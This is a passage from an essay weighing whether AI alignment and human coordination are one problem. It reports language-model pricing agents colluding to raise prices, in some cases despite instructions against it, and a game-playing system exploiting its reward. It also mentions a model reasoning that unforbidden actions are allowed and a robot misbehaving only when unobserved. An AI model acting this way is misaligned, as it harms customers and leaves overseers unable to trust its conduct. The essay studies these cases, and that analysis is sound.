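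AI capabilities may already be advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. This estimate comes from a METR investigation of Anthropic, which the AI commentator Zvi discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully drive its own improvement less than a year away.

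If D is 12 months, an auditor that takes a year to adopt will be too late even if it exists today. Only tools that a few people could start using within months would still help, such as a mediator for company heads or software that helps human inspectors read records. If Naam is right that real work is changing more slowly than the benchmarks, there may be time for the auditor too.

### Whether building the tools hastens the danger

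Work on a tool gains people time only if it brings the tool forward by more than it brings the danger forward.

Forethought considers negotiation tools peripheral to AI progress. They could speed up dangerous AI by adding to the excitement that attracts investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. It is more cautious about tools such as automated research, where progress in one field may spill over into another. For these tools, it would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the preparations people could have made in the extra time they would have had without it.

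80,000 Hours adds that the money involved is tiny compared with the billions companies already spend on AI. Adding $10 million to $10 billion increases spending by 0.1%. If AI progress sped up by the same proportion, a danger two years away would arrive less than a day sooner.

That answers the worry about money better than the worry about ideas. Forethought recommends tests of negotiating skill because developers train their systems to do well on tests. A system that scored well would probably be good at persuading people and guessing what they would accept, and any developer could train on the test for its own purposes. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that forecasting might make AI better at planning, and it prefers fact-checking tools to those that depend on strategic planning or persuasion. But delegates need to plan and persuade, so the tools that rivals most need may be less peripheral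 than Forethought suggests.

Forethought also argues that speeding up good technology is easier than slowing down bad technology, because builders don't need anyone's consent and will annoy fewer people. This is true, but it doesn't show that speeding up good technology is enough, since the developers of dangerous systems don't need anyone's consent either.

### Who has the better delegate

If one side has a stronger AI delegate, the other may lose without noticing. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, let Claude models trade their belongings for them. The models interviewed the employees, then haggled on their own over items such as a snowboard and a broken bicycle. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

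Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, and in two of them it secretly gave about half the people Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, while the rest had the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku sold the broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

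The people with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. Among the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. These were colleagues trading small items, so the price gaps may not carry over to bargaining between companies. People reading a treaty would also examine its terms more carefully than someone buying a used bicycle, but they still wouldn't see the deal a better delegate could have won.

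AI developers are likely to have the best delegates. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, notes that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than those the public can use. A regulator bargaining with a company over safety tests might therefore face a stronger AI system than any it could buy. A shared mediator would reduce this advantage because both sides would depend on the same system. The company could still use its own model to prepare, however.

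Companies with more computing power could also run more copies for longer. Forethought warns that facilitation, arbitration and negotiation tools might by default help wealthy actors most, because the tools could be expensive to run. If so, the public would get the benefits last.

### AI agents that fix prices

Small groups also have a head start because, as Mancur Olson argued, they find it easier to coordinate. Economists have seen similar coordination, called *collusion*, among AI agents that set prices. Firms collude when they act together to keep prices above the competitive level, so their customers pay more.

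In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in charge of two competing firms for 300 rounds. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit, said nothing about cooperating and gave them no way to talk to each other. The agents soon set prices above the competitive level, and the plans they wrote for themselves included concerns about price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

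Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers. They used a version of the DeepSeek-R1 model and told the agents to care about long-run profit:

| AI sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Three sellers took longer than two to settle on a price, but the price was higher. Five sellers did not develop lasting collusion during the experiment. Collusion between two sellers also weakened when one pursued only immediate profit or had less market data. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely reduced prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

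Four AI sellers can sometimes collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Jun Yeong Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which each of four firms earned 0.08 a round if all competed and 0.20 if all charged the monopoly price. If one then cut its price to 1.50 while the others held theirs at about 2.05, it earned 0.34 and each of the others earned 0.08. Each firm was therefore tempted to undercut the others, as in the prisoner's dilemma between the two AI companies. Yet four Claude agents together captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought, and four Gemini agents captured 72 per cent.

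Four DeepSeek agents captured only 24 per cent of the extra profit, so the choice of model may partly explain why collusion was weaker in Keppo and colleagues' four-seller market. GPT agents captured none of it, because they raised prices so high that customers stopped buying. Jun Yeong Lee used each provider's cheapest model, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. He also found that mixing models from different companies did not by itself reduce collusion.

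How firms use the models also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high if they set a new price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices. Agents that revised their pricing only occasionally, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

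Jun Yeong Lee cites some evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. It found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. The study concerned pricing software in general, so it doesn't show that language models have raised prices in real markets.

These experiments support the worry that AI will help small groups coordinate before it helps the public. The sellers cooperated without any philanthropic funding, and their customers had no comparable tool for organising against them. The results offer less hope for a coordinated pause in AI development, because a seller in these markets usually sees its rivals' prices after every round and can respond immediately, while an AI company can't see whether a rival is training a model in secret.

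### Coups and hostile factions

Forethought fears that small groups will use coordination tools to plot coups as well as to fix prices. A conspiracy is hard to organise because the plotters must reveal themselves to people who may report them. If a general has to approach ten colonels, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting him, he has only a 35 per cent chance of not being reported. Confidential AI matchmaking could remove much of this risk by introducing people only if they already wanted the same thing.

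Citizens who want to resist a dictator have the same difficulty, and the same tool could help them find each other. Forethought notes that tyrants have always tried to limit people's ability to form networks. But a dictator can ban the tool or read its data, and the army may get it first. Data that others can see invites surveillance, while complete secrecy protects criminals, and Forethought has no settled answer to this dilemma.

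Automated agreements could also weaken an everyday reason to behave decently. A trader who needs his neighbours' goodwill can't cheat them often. If software found his partners and enforced his contracts, he might need much less goodwill. Forethought fears that this would lead to more selfishness and crime.

Large groups could become dangerous too, if they turn into the hostile factions that one of Douglas's readers feared. Forethought's article on how AI may change what people believe describes how this might happen. People withdraw into AI systems that filter what they see, and colleagues tend to use similar filters. Institutions then get a distorted picture of the world without anyone in charge choosing it, and regulation comes too late. Coordination tools would help each faction act on its mistaken beliefs.

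Forethought thinks such changes reinforce themselves, because people who reason badly also choose bad tools for reasoning. People and institutions adapt to new ways of being misled, but only at human speed. Forethought also describes a better outcome, in which people use software that traces claims to their sources and highlights loaded language. Politicians would switch to subtler wording, but a claim's source would be hard to fake, so the public would still be better informed.

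### The comparison with the internet

People also expected the internet to improve coordination. The commenter under Douglas's post who was unimpressed by the internet's record said that, in 1980, he would have expected it to do far more good for coordination than a model like Claude 4. He thought people who push AI towards better uses should expect about as much influence as internet activists had.

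But another reader, who first went online in the early 1990s, wrote that the early internet was surprisingly cooperative because reputation mattered and people followed informal rules of good behaviour. In his account, it went wrong after companies such as Facebook began measuring how long people stayed and learned that anger kept them there. He thought language models were at a similar early stage, and that business and national security would soon push them in worse directions.

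Douglas agreed that current models would by default make matters both better and worse. But he thought AI had some advantages over the internet. One was that the coordination problems are so urgent that people might be more motivated to solve them. Much also depends on informing a few powerful decision-makers, which he considered slightly easier than changing how everyone communicates.

Another difference is that the internet made messages easy to send but left people to read them and work out what they could all accept. AI can do some of that work, although it can also flood people with convincing nonsense. So the comparison is weak evidence that AI tools can't help, but good evidence that a useful technology may get worse once its owners find a more profitable use for it. People preferred flattering chatbots to candid ones, which suggests this could happen again.

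Twitter's history also supports building coordination tools early, before companies and users settle into something worse. The site, now X, began testing Community Notes only in 2021, about fifteen years after it opened. By then hundreds of millions of people had formed their habits without it.

### Designs that favour defence

Forethought supports designs it calls *defence-favoured*, which should help people protect themselves more than they help people do harm. It argues that somebody will build coordination tools anyway, so careful people should get involved early enough to influence which versions appear and who gets them.

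This is a reasonable argument for building the safer versions, but Forethought admits that it isn't yet confident which those are. Safeguards are also easy to remove. If a facilitation tool is safe because it publishes its record, a cartel could copy the software and turn the publishing off, so the safeguard would protect the public only from groups that chose to keep it.

80,000 Hours is less worried, because it thinks truly malicious people are rare and most harmful decisions come from confusion or failed cooperation. But harmful coordination doesn't require malice. The pricing agents were only following an instruction to maximise profit, and the managers of two AI companies could sincerely believe a private agreement to resist regulation was good for the world. 80,000 Hours also wants key institutions to have good tools, which would make such agreements easier to challenge.

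Telling AI agents not to collude may not be enough to stop them. Jun Yeong Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but external enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect may depend on the model and the market. A public authority would be unwise to rely on instructions that the colluding firms write themselves.

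A tool for the two AI companies could include a similar outside check. The AI auditor could keep the companies' code and test results secret while showing a public regulator every promise it had agreed to monitor. They could still verify a pause, but they couldn't use the auditor to enforce a secret agreement against the public unless the regulator let them.

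## Whether alignment and human coordination are one problem

A public regulator that oversees the AI auditor needs oversight too. Its officials may be hoping for a job at one of the companies, and few citizens could follow the evidence the officials read. In *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, Douglas points out that AI researchers are trying to solve several problems for machines that people have only partly solved for institutions. One is *corrigibility*, or willingness to accept correction, which a ministry facing reform may lack. Another is *scalable oversight*, which means checking work that is too large or too difficult for the checker to do. A third is preventing *mesa-optimisers*, processes that arise inside a system and pursue their own goals, much as a department may fight for a budget it doesn't need.

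Parallels like these lead some people to say that alignment and human coordination are one problem. They may mean any of four things:

- Both require one party to act for another under instructions that can't cover every situation.
- One mathematical theory should describe minds, groups and AI systems.
- People have to align AI and the institutions that direct it together.
- Economies and states can drift away from human interests, and AI makes this worse.

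Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest.

### The contract that left out the vase

An ideal contract would specify what the agent earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and some events are hard to prove in court. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that developers face similar limits when they write a *reward function*, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to spin in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

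Their main example is a job moving boxes across a room. Suppose a mover earns $1 a box and can carry 60 boxes in an hour. After she signs the contract, somebody puts a vase in her path. If she walks around it, she will carry only 50 boxes. The contract doesn't mention vases, so under its wording alone she would earn $10 more by knocking the vase over.

The mover walks around the vase anyway. If it is worth $80 and there is an even chance that her employer will make her pay for it, breaking it costs her $40 on average. She might also lose future customers, and she would probably feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe these consequences as *implied terms*, which law and custom add to the written contract. Courts enforce some of them, and other people enforce more by refusing to deal with anyone who has a bad reputation. Guilt works even when she is alone. She also benefits from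 implied terms, since no court would expect her to finish the job if the employer locked her out. Because both sides know roughly how others would fill the gaps, they can safely sign a short contract.

Suppose a robot gets one point for each box it moves, and a vase stands in its path. With only this written contract to guide it, the robot will break the vase, because it scores 60 by going through the vase and 50 by going around it. Its developer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the next obstacle might be a sleeping cat. A penalty for changing anything in the room would discourage the robot from moving the boxes. Whether breaking the vase is acceptable also depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred and that breaking it will make them worse.

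Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing a community's norms into a robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They would have the robot learn to predict which actions the community would judge wrong, and subtract points for those actions. The deduction might be 100 points multiplied by P, the predicted probability that people would condemn the action. If breaking the vase gains 10 points and loses 100P, the robot goes around it whenever P is above 10 per cent. P might be 90 per cent in an ordinary office and 5 per cent in the medical emergency, so the same rule correctly makes the robot avoid the vase in the office and break it in the emergency.

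The prediction has to be about what people would think if they knew everything. If developers instead trained the robot on acts people had punished, it might learn to break vases only when nobody was looking.

In 2018 few machines could have made such predictions. Language models have since learned a great deal of law, etiquette and gossip, and they can usually tell that a mover shouldn't break a vase. Getting them to give that knowledge enough weight when they act is harder. In tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that nobody had explicitly forbidden an action, and a mover who reasoned that way would break the vase.

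### What the contract comparison covers

Contract theory also gives AI developers some practical advice. Schools often pay teachers a salary instead of a bonus for test scores, because a bonus would draw effort away from whatever the tests don't measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that it also learns to make room for other drivers. But a salary works partly because teachers have other reasons to teach well, such as pride and the opinion of their colleagues, whereas a car that got no reward for either task would learn neither.

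Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that a human agent arrives with her own goals and needs a reason to serve someone else's, whereas developers choose an AI system's goal. They think this difference shrinks once training has given the system a goal that isn't quite what its developers meant, because the system and its developers then have different goals, like a self-interested worker and an employer.

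The comparison also applies to part of human coordination. The two companies' dispute over whether fixing an old model counted as "training" came from the same kind of gap as the missing vase. An AI arbitrator would fill that gap by asking what both companies would reasonably have expected.

The race is different because neither company works for the other, and both may know exactly what being careful means. In the prisoner's dilemma, they race because each does better by racing, whatever the other does, and filling every gap in the contract wouldn't change that unless somebody also enforced it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would still call the result a misalignment, since they use the word for any failure to bring one person's decisions into line with the interests of others, including failures of markets. In that broad sense, alignment and coordination are one problem almost by definition,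 but it doesn't follow that a method that fixes a reward function will also stop a race.

### One theory for minds, companies and states

Alignment and human coordination would be more deeply connected if the same mathematics described an AI system, a company and a state. Jan Kulveit calls for a theory of this kind in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude. He observes that agents often consist of other agents. A company contains departments, which contain people, and a person contains conflicting desires. An AI system may also contain parts that track different aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

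Kulveit counts a collection as an agent if treating it as though it had beliefs and goals helps to predict what it does, a test he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This helps with an ant colony or a company, but not much with a crowd in a shopping centre. He wants a theory that describes the whole and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object, so that a result about a company and its staff would also apply to an AI system and its parts. The theory should describe conflicts between levels, such as a company that gains power at its employees' expense. Ideally, it would also define what it means for the whole to be kind to its parts. As far as he knows, no such theory exists.

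The standard answer in economics is to add up what the members want. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group that chooses as consistently as a rational individual must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose the two companies pool their interests and divide 100 AI chips, with weights of 0.51 on the first company's utility and 0.49 on the second's. If each company's utility is proportional to the number of chips it gets, the sum is largest when the first company gets all 100. If each company's utility is the square root of that number, the split is 52 to 48. The second result looks fair, but each company could get more chips by misreporting how much it needs them. A useful theory of groups would have to explain why members tell the truth and why a member that loses out stays in the group.

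A reviewer of Kulveit's essay agreed that researchers need to know when a group counts as one agent, but doubted that hierarchy was the right way to think about it. The reviewer offered a very simple model, in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. In this model, two people can each act with intent even if the pair, considered as one agent, does not. For example, two people each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. Each could have a good reason to toss, for instance if she believes that the other will anticipate any definite choice and beat her. But tossing both coins can't be the single best option for the pair, because it makes all four outcomes equally likely, and their average value can't be higher than the value of the best one.

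The model is too simple for the AI race. If both companies definitely choose to race, some goal would rank that outcome highest, so under the model the pair would count as a single agent that wants to race. A theory useful for coordination has to distinguish agents that share a purpose from agents stuck in an outcome none of them wants.

Kulveit compares the present state of the subject to the time before game theory, when people studied war, gambling and board games separately and few suspected that mathematics could connect them. The comparison is a good argument for looking for a common theory. But game theory applies to both poker and nuclear deterrence, and it doesn't follow that governments can prevent a nuclear war by getting better at poker. A common theory of alignment and human coordination would likewise prove little about which to work on first.

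### Aligning AI and institutions together

An aligned AI system can serve a harmful institution, and we don't need a new theory of agency to see this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who joins a social network to feel closer to other people. The recommendation software records that wish as engagement, the company records the engagement as daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Software that keeps this person scrolling until two in the morning does what the company intends, so it is aligned in the sense used here, even though it has not brought the user closer to anyone.

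Edelman and colleagues call for aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value at roughly the same time. They give three reasons why both are so often misaligned with those values. Incentives at one level distort values at another, as in the social network. Shared goals can be hard to express, so a public debate about education becomes one about test scores, and nobody mentions raising creative citizens. And laws take years to change, while technology changes much faster.

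Their remedy is *thick models of value*. A list of someone's choices doesn't show whether she works late out of ambition or because her boss expects it. A thick model would record reasons as well as choices and separate lasting values from habits, fads and addictions. If someone asked for help with her health, an AI assistant with such a model might find out that she wanted energy and enjoyment and had little interest in living as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues also want to use these models in negotiation, where knowing why each side wants something can reveal a better deal. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

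Aligning AI in the narrow sense doesn't require humanity to agree first on whom it should serve. A developer can make a coding system do what its user intends without settling anything between that user and the rest of the world. People sometimes make the stronger claim that nobody can align AI without such agreement, but Edelman and colleagues don't. They write that their plan doesn't impose any single vision of a good life, and they expect people to go on disagreeing. The stronger claim becomes more plausible as a system gains authority. If governments gave a superintelligence the final say over war, somebody would have to decide whose wishes it followed when they conflicted.

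The social network example shows that people need both good AI and good institutions. That alone doesn't mean working on both at once, but a better reason to do so is that failure on either can undo progress on the other. If engineers replace the software with a version that helps people make friends, a company that earns money from screen time will probably switch it off. And if the company changes its business but nobody knows how to build software that recognises friendship, it will have nothing better to offer. Since neither fix lasts long alone, the people working on them would do well to move in small steps and share what they learn.

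### When institutions stop needing people

The social network harms its users, but it still depends on them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about AI ending this kind of dependence. They argue that people influence economies, cultures and states explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because these systems can't function without human workers, thinkers and customers and so have to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over more of the work, both kinds of influence could weaken without any sudden rebellion by machines. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*.

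Suppose a government collects 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. It has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work, even if its leaders care little about them. If AI did most of the work and taxes on wages supplied only 10 per cent of the revenue, a general strike would hardly affect the budget. People could still vote, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

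Every AI system in this story could be doing what its principal intends, whether that is collecting taxes for the tax office or making goods for the factory. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual systems isn't enough, and researchers also need to study how to keep whole societies responsive to people. Better coordination may not be enough either, because a government and a few large companies could cooperate smoothly while needing almost nobody else.

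One reply is that people with aligned AI would see this coming and use their AI systems to prevent it, which is close to the position Christiano took against Critch. This works only if people get such systems while they still have the power to act on the advice. *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique, instead observes that gradual accounts of this type assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If so, an agreement that slowed AI would interrupt the process and give people time to protect their position, but they would have to want the agreement before they had lost the power to insist on it.

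### The Federal Reserve comparison

If controlling institutions and controlling AI were the same problem, methods that work on one should work on the other. A commenter under Douglas's post tested this idea with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The commenter thought the Fed should be compared with a future AI that could do everything the Fed does. The Fed has been much harder to oversee than Claude Opus 4, an AI model of the time, but that model couldn't have run a central bank.

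By that standard, the Fed looks remarkably well behaved. Congress can tell it to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and it will mostly do so within legal and ethical limits. The commenter thought people would call the alignment problem solved if somebody built an AI with the Fed's powers that was as easy to control, and thought the same was true of armies, universities and large companies.

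The commenter later realised that Douglas had never said institutions were harder to align than AI. Douglas had only meant that institutions have their own versions of many alignment problems, and he said he wasn't sure which were harder. The comparison is still a useful test of the one-problem view.

The Fed's failures have limits. In June 2022, American consumer prices were 9.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, although the Fed aims for inflation of about 2 per cent. It raised interest rates, answered questions in Congress, and didn't try to stop Congress from changing the law. One reason is that people run the Fed. Its economists shop with the money they manage, they could go to prison for fraud, and most of them would refuse an order to ruin the country. The Fed's legal mandate doesn't have to mention these constraints, just as a mover's contract doesn't have to mention that he shouldn't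 break a vase. If AI systems replaced the staff, the mandate would be the same, but the unwritten constraints would disappear unless somebody had trained them into the systems.

The Fed is a favorable example, however. Governments are staffed by people too, and in the twentieth century they killed tens of millions of their own citizens. The commenter was also comparing a real institution with an imagined AI, so the conclusion depends on how badly one expects that AI to behave.

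Douglas thought aligned AI would only partly free people from the problem of controlling institutions. Even if an AI did the Fed's job, somebody would have to decide what the AI answered to. If it answered to an institution, people would still have to control that institution. If it answered to some combination of everyone's preferences, they would have to work out how to combine them, which is hard in a different way.

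### Differences that matter in practice

The same commenter listed ways institutions might be harder to align than AI. The table compares the two on each point, and the last row comes from the comparison with human contracts.

| | AI system | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers can copy it and try it on thousands of invented cases | Nobody can copy it, so most lessons come from real events |
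| Looking inside | Researchers can read every number in it, though they understand few of them | Investigators can read memos and question staff, but can't inspect their brains |
| Changing it | Training can improve it through many small adjustments | Reformers change laws, staff and budgets, with effects that are hard to predict |
| Starting point | Developers can build a new one | Powerful institutions already exist and may resist |
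| Values | Training has to supply them | Staff bring ordinary human values with them |

The first four rows favour AI, and the fifth favours institutions. The fourth could also favour institutions, as the commenter noted, because people have long experience with powerful institutions and none with equally powerful AI systems. The table doesn't settle which task is harder, but it does show that the tools are different, so learning to adjust a model in millions of small steps doesn't teach a developer how to reform a ministry.

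*Solving coordination won't solve alignment*, a 2026 essay about groups of AI systems, distinguishes the two problems differently. It responds to the suggestion that a superintelligence would have to solve alignment to make full use of its AI helpers. According to the essay, the open problems of alignment are shaping what a new mind ends up wanting and overseeing a mind more capable than one's own. A system that divides its work among copies of itself can avoid both, because the copies already exist and are no smarter than it is. Copies given different instructions might still behave differently, but a supervisor of equal ability can check them.

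AI systems from different developers couldn't assume they were alike, so they would need incentives, verification and security, which people also use with strangers whose values they don't share. A trader doesn't need to know what her customer ultimately wants if both have reputations to protect and can go to court. AI systems might also prove to each other what code they were running, or deposit money that they would lose by cheating. The essay makes one exception for an AI that builds a successor smarter than itself. That AI would face the alignment problem its developers face now if it had lasting goals that it wanted the successor to share. An AI that merely followed instructions might build the successor without caring what the successor would want.

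The essay mentions coordination among people only briefly, but its distinction applies to the two companies. They already exist, they are about equally capable, and neither has to change what the other wants. They can both wait four months even if they dislike each other, as long as each can check on the other and would lose more by cheating than it would gain. Aligning the larger model they are waiting to train is a different kind of task, because the model doesn't exist yet and may become more capable than anyone checking it.

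The line between alignment and coordination is less clear among humans than the essay makes it among machines. People face problems like alignment too, since parents and schools shape new minds, and patients depend on surgeons who know far more than they do. But children inherit much the same emotions as their parents, and a patient who suspects malpractice can ask another surgeon. AI developers can't rely on a shared inheritance, and they may have no equally capable AI system that they already trust to check the new one.

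Alignment and human coordination are two problems, because people could solve either one and still face the other. The two companies could align their systems perfectly and still race, since each system would serve a company that gains by racing. They could also cooperate perfectly, build the larger model together, and lose control of it because nobody on the combined team knew how to align it. Solving either problem would still help with the other.

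### What becomes of "first"

The philanthropist can now ask how much her spending on one problem would help with the other. Suppose alignment and coordination each need $10 million of work, and every dollar spent on one also does s dollars' worth of work on the other. If s is 1, the two are one problem. She needs $10 million in total and can spend it on either, so it makes no sense to ask which should come first. If s is 0, she needs $20 million. For values in between, the cheapest plan is to split the money evenly, which costs 20/(1 + s) million dollars, or about $15.4 million when s is 0.3. If she instead spent everything on alignment because she believed the problems were one, she would need about $33 million to finish both.

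Nobody has measured s, and the arguments about contracts and agency suggest only that it is more than zero. Both arguments give her a reason to look for methods that serve both purposes, but neither settles the order of work. Someone who accepts the contract comparison could start with alignment, because developers have direct control over how they train a system, or with agreements between people, because building a superintelligence adds one more agent to control, and a much stranger one than any human official.

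The arguments about institutions have no bearing on s. They are reasons to think she needs both kinds of work, and she might need both even if neither helped the other. She would still have to start with one. Edelman and colleagues give her a reason to alternate between alignment and institutional reform in short steps. "First" could still describe the next step, such as testing a mediator on a small dispute before relying on it in a larger one. The word would be meaningless only if neither task could begin until the other was complete, but both have already begun. Researchers have made some progress on AI systems, and people have been improving institutions for centuries.

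If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, citizens can strengthen their control over governments most easily while governments still depend on their work and taxes. Alignment research may get easier as better models become available to study, but this part of coordination would get harder. It would therefore make sense to start some institutional reform first, even if alignment were the bigger problem. The two tasks would also have different deadlines, so they couldn't be the same task.

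Disputes like the one over the word "training" could be the basis for a project that helps with both alignment and coordination. The philanthropist could pay lawyers and engineers to collect several thousand incomplete agreements and record how courts or ordinary people filled each gap. Researchers could test whether AI systems fill the gaps in the same way, and whether they still do so when another reading would earn them a higher score. The results would help developers build a coding system that doesn't exploit careless instructions. They would also show the two companies how far they could trust an AI arbitrator to fill the gaps in their own contract.
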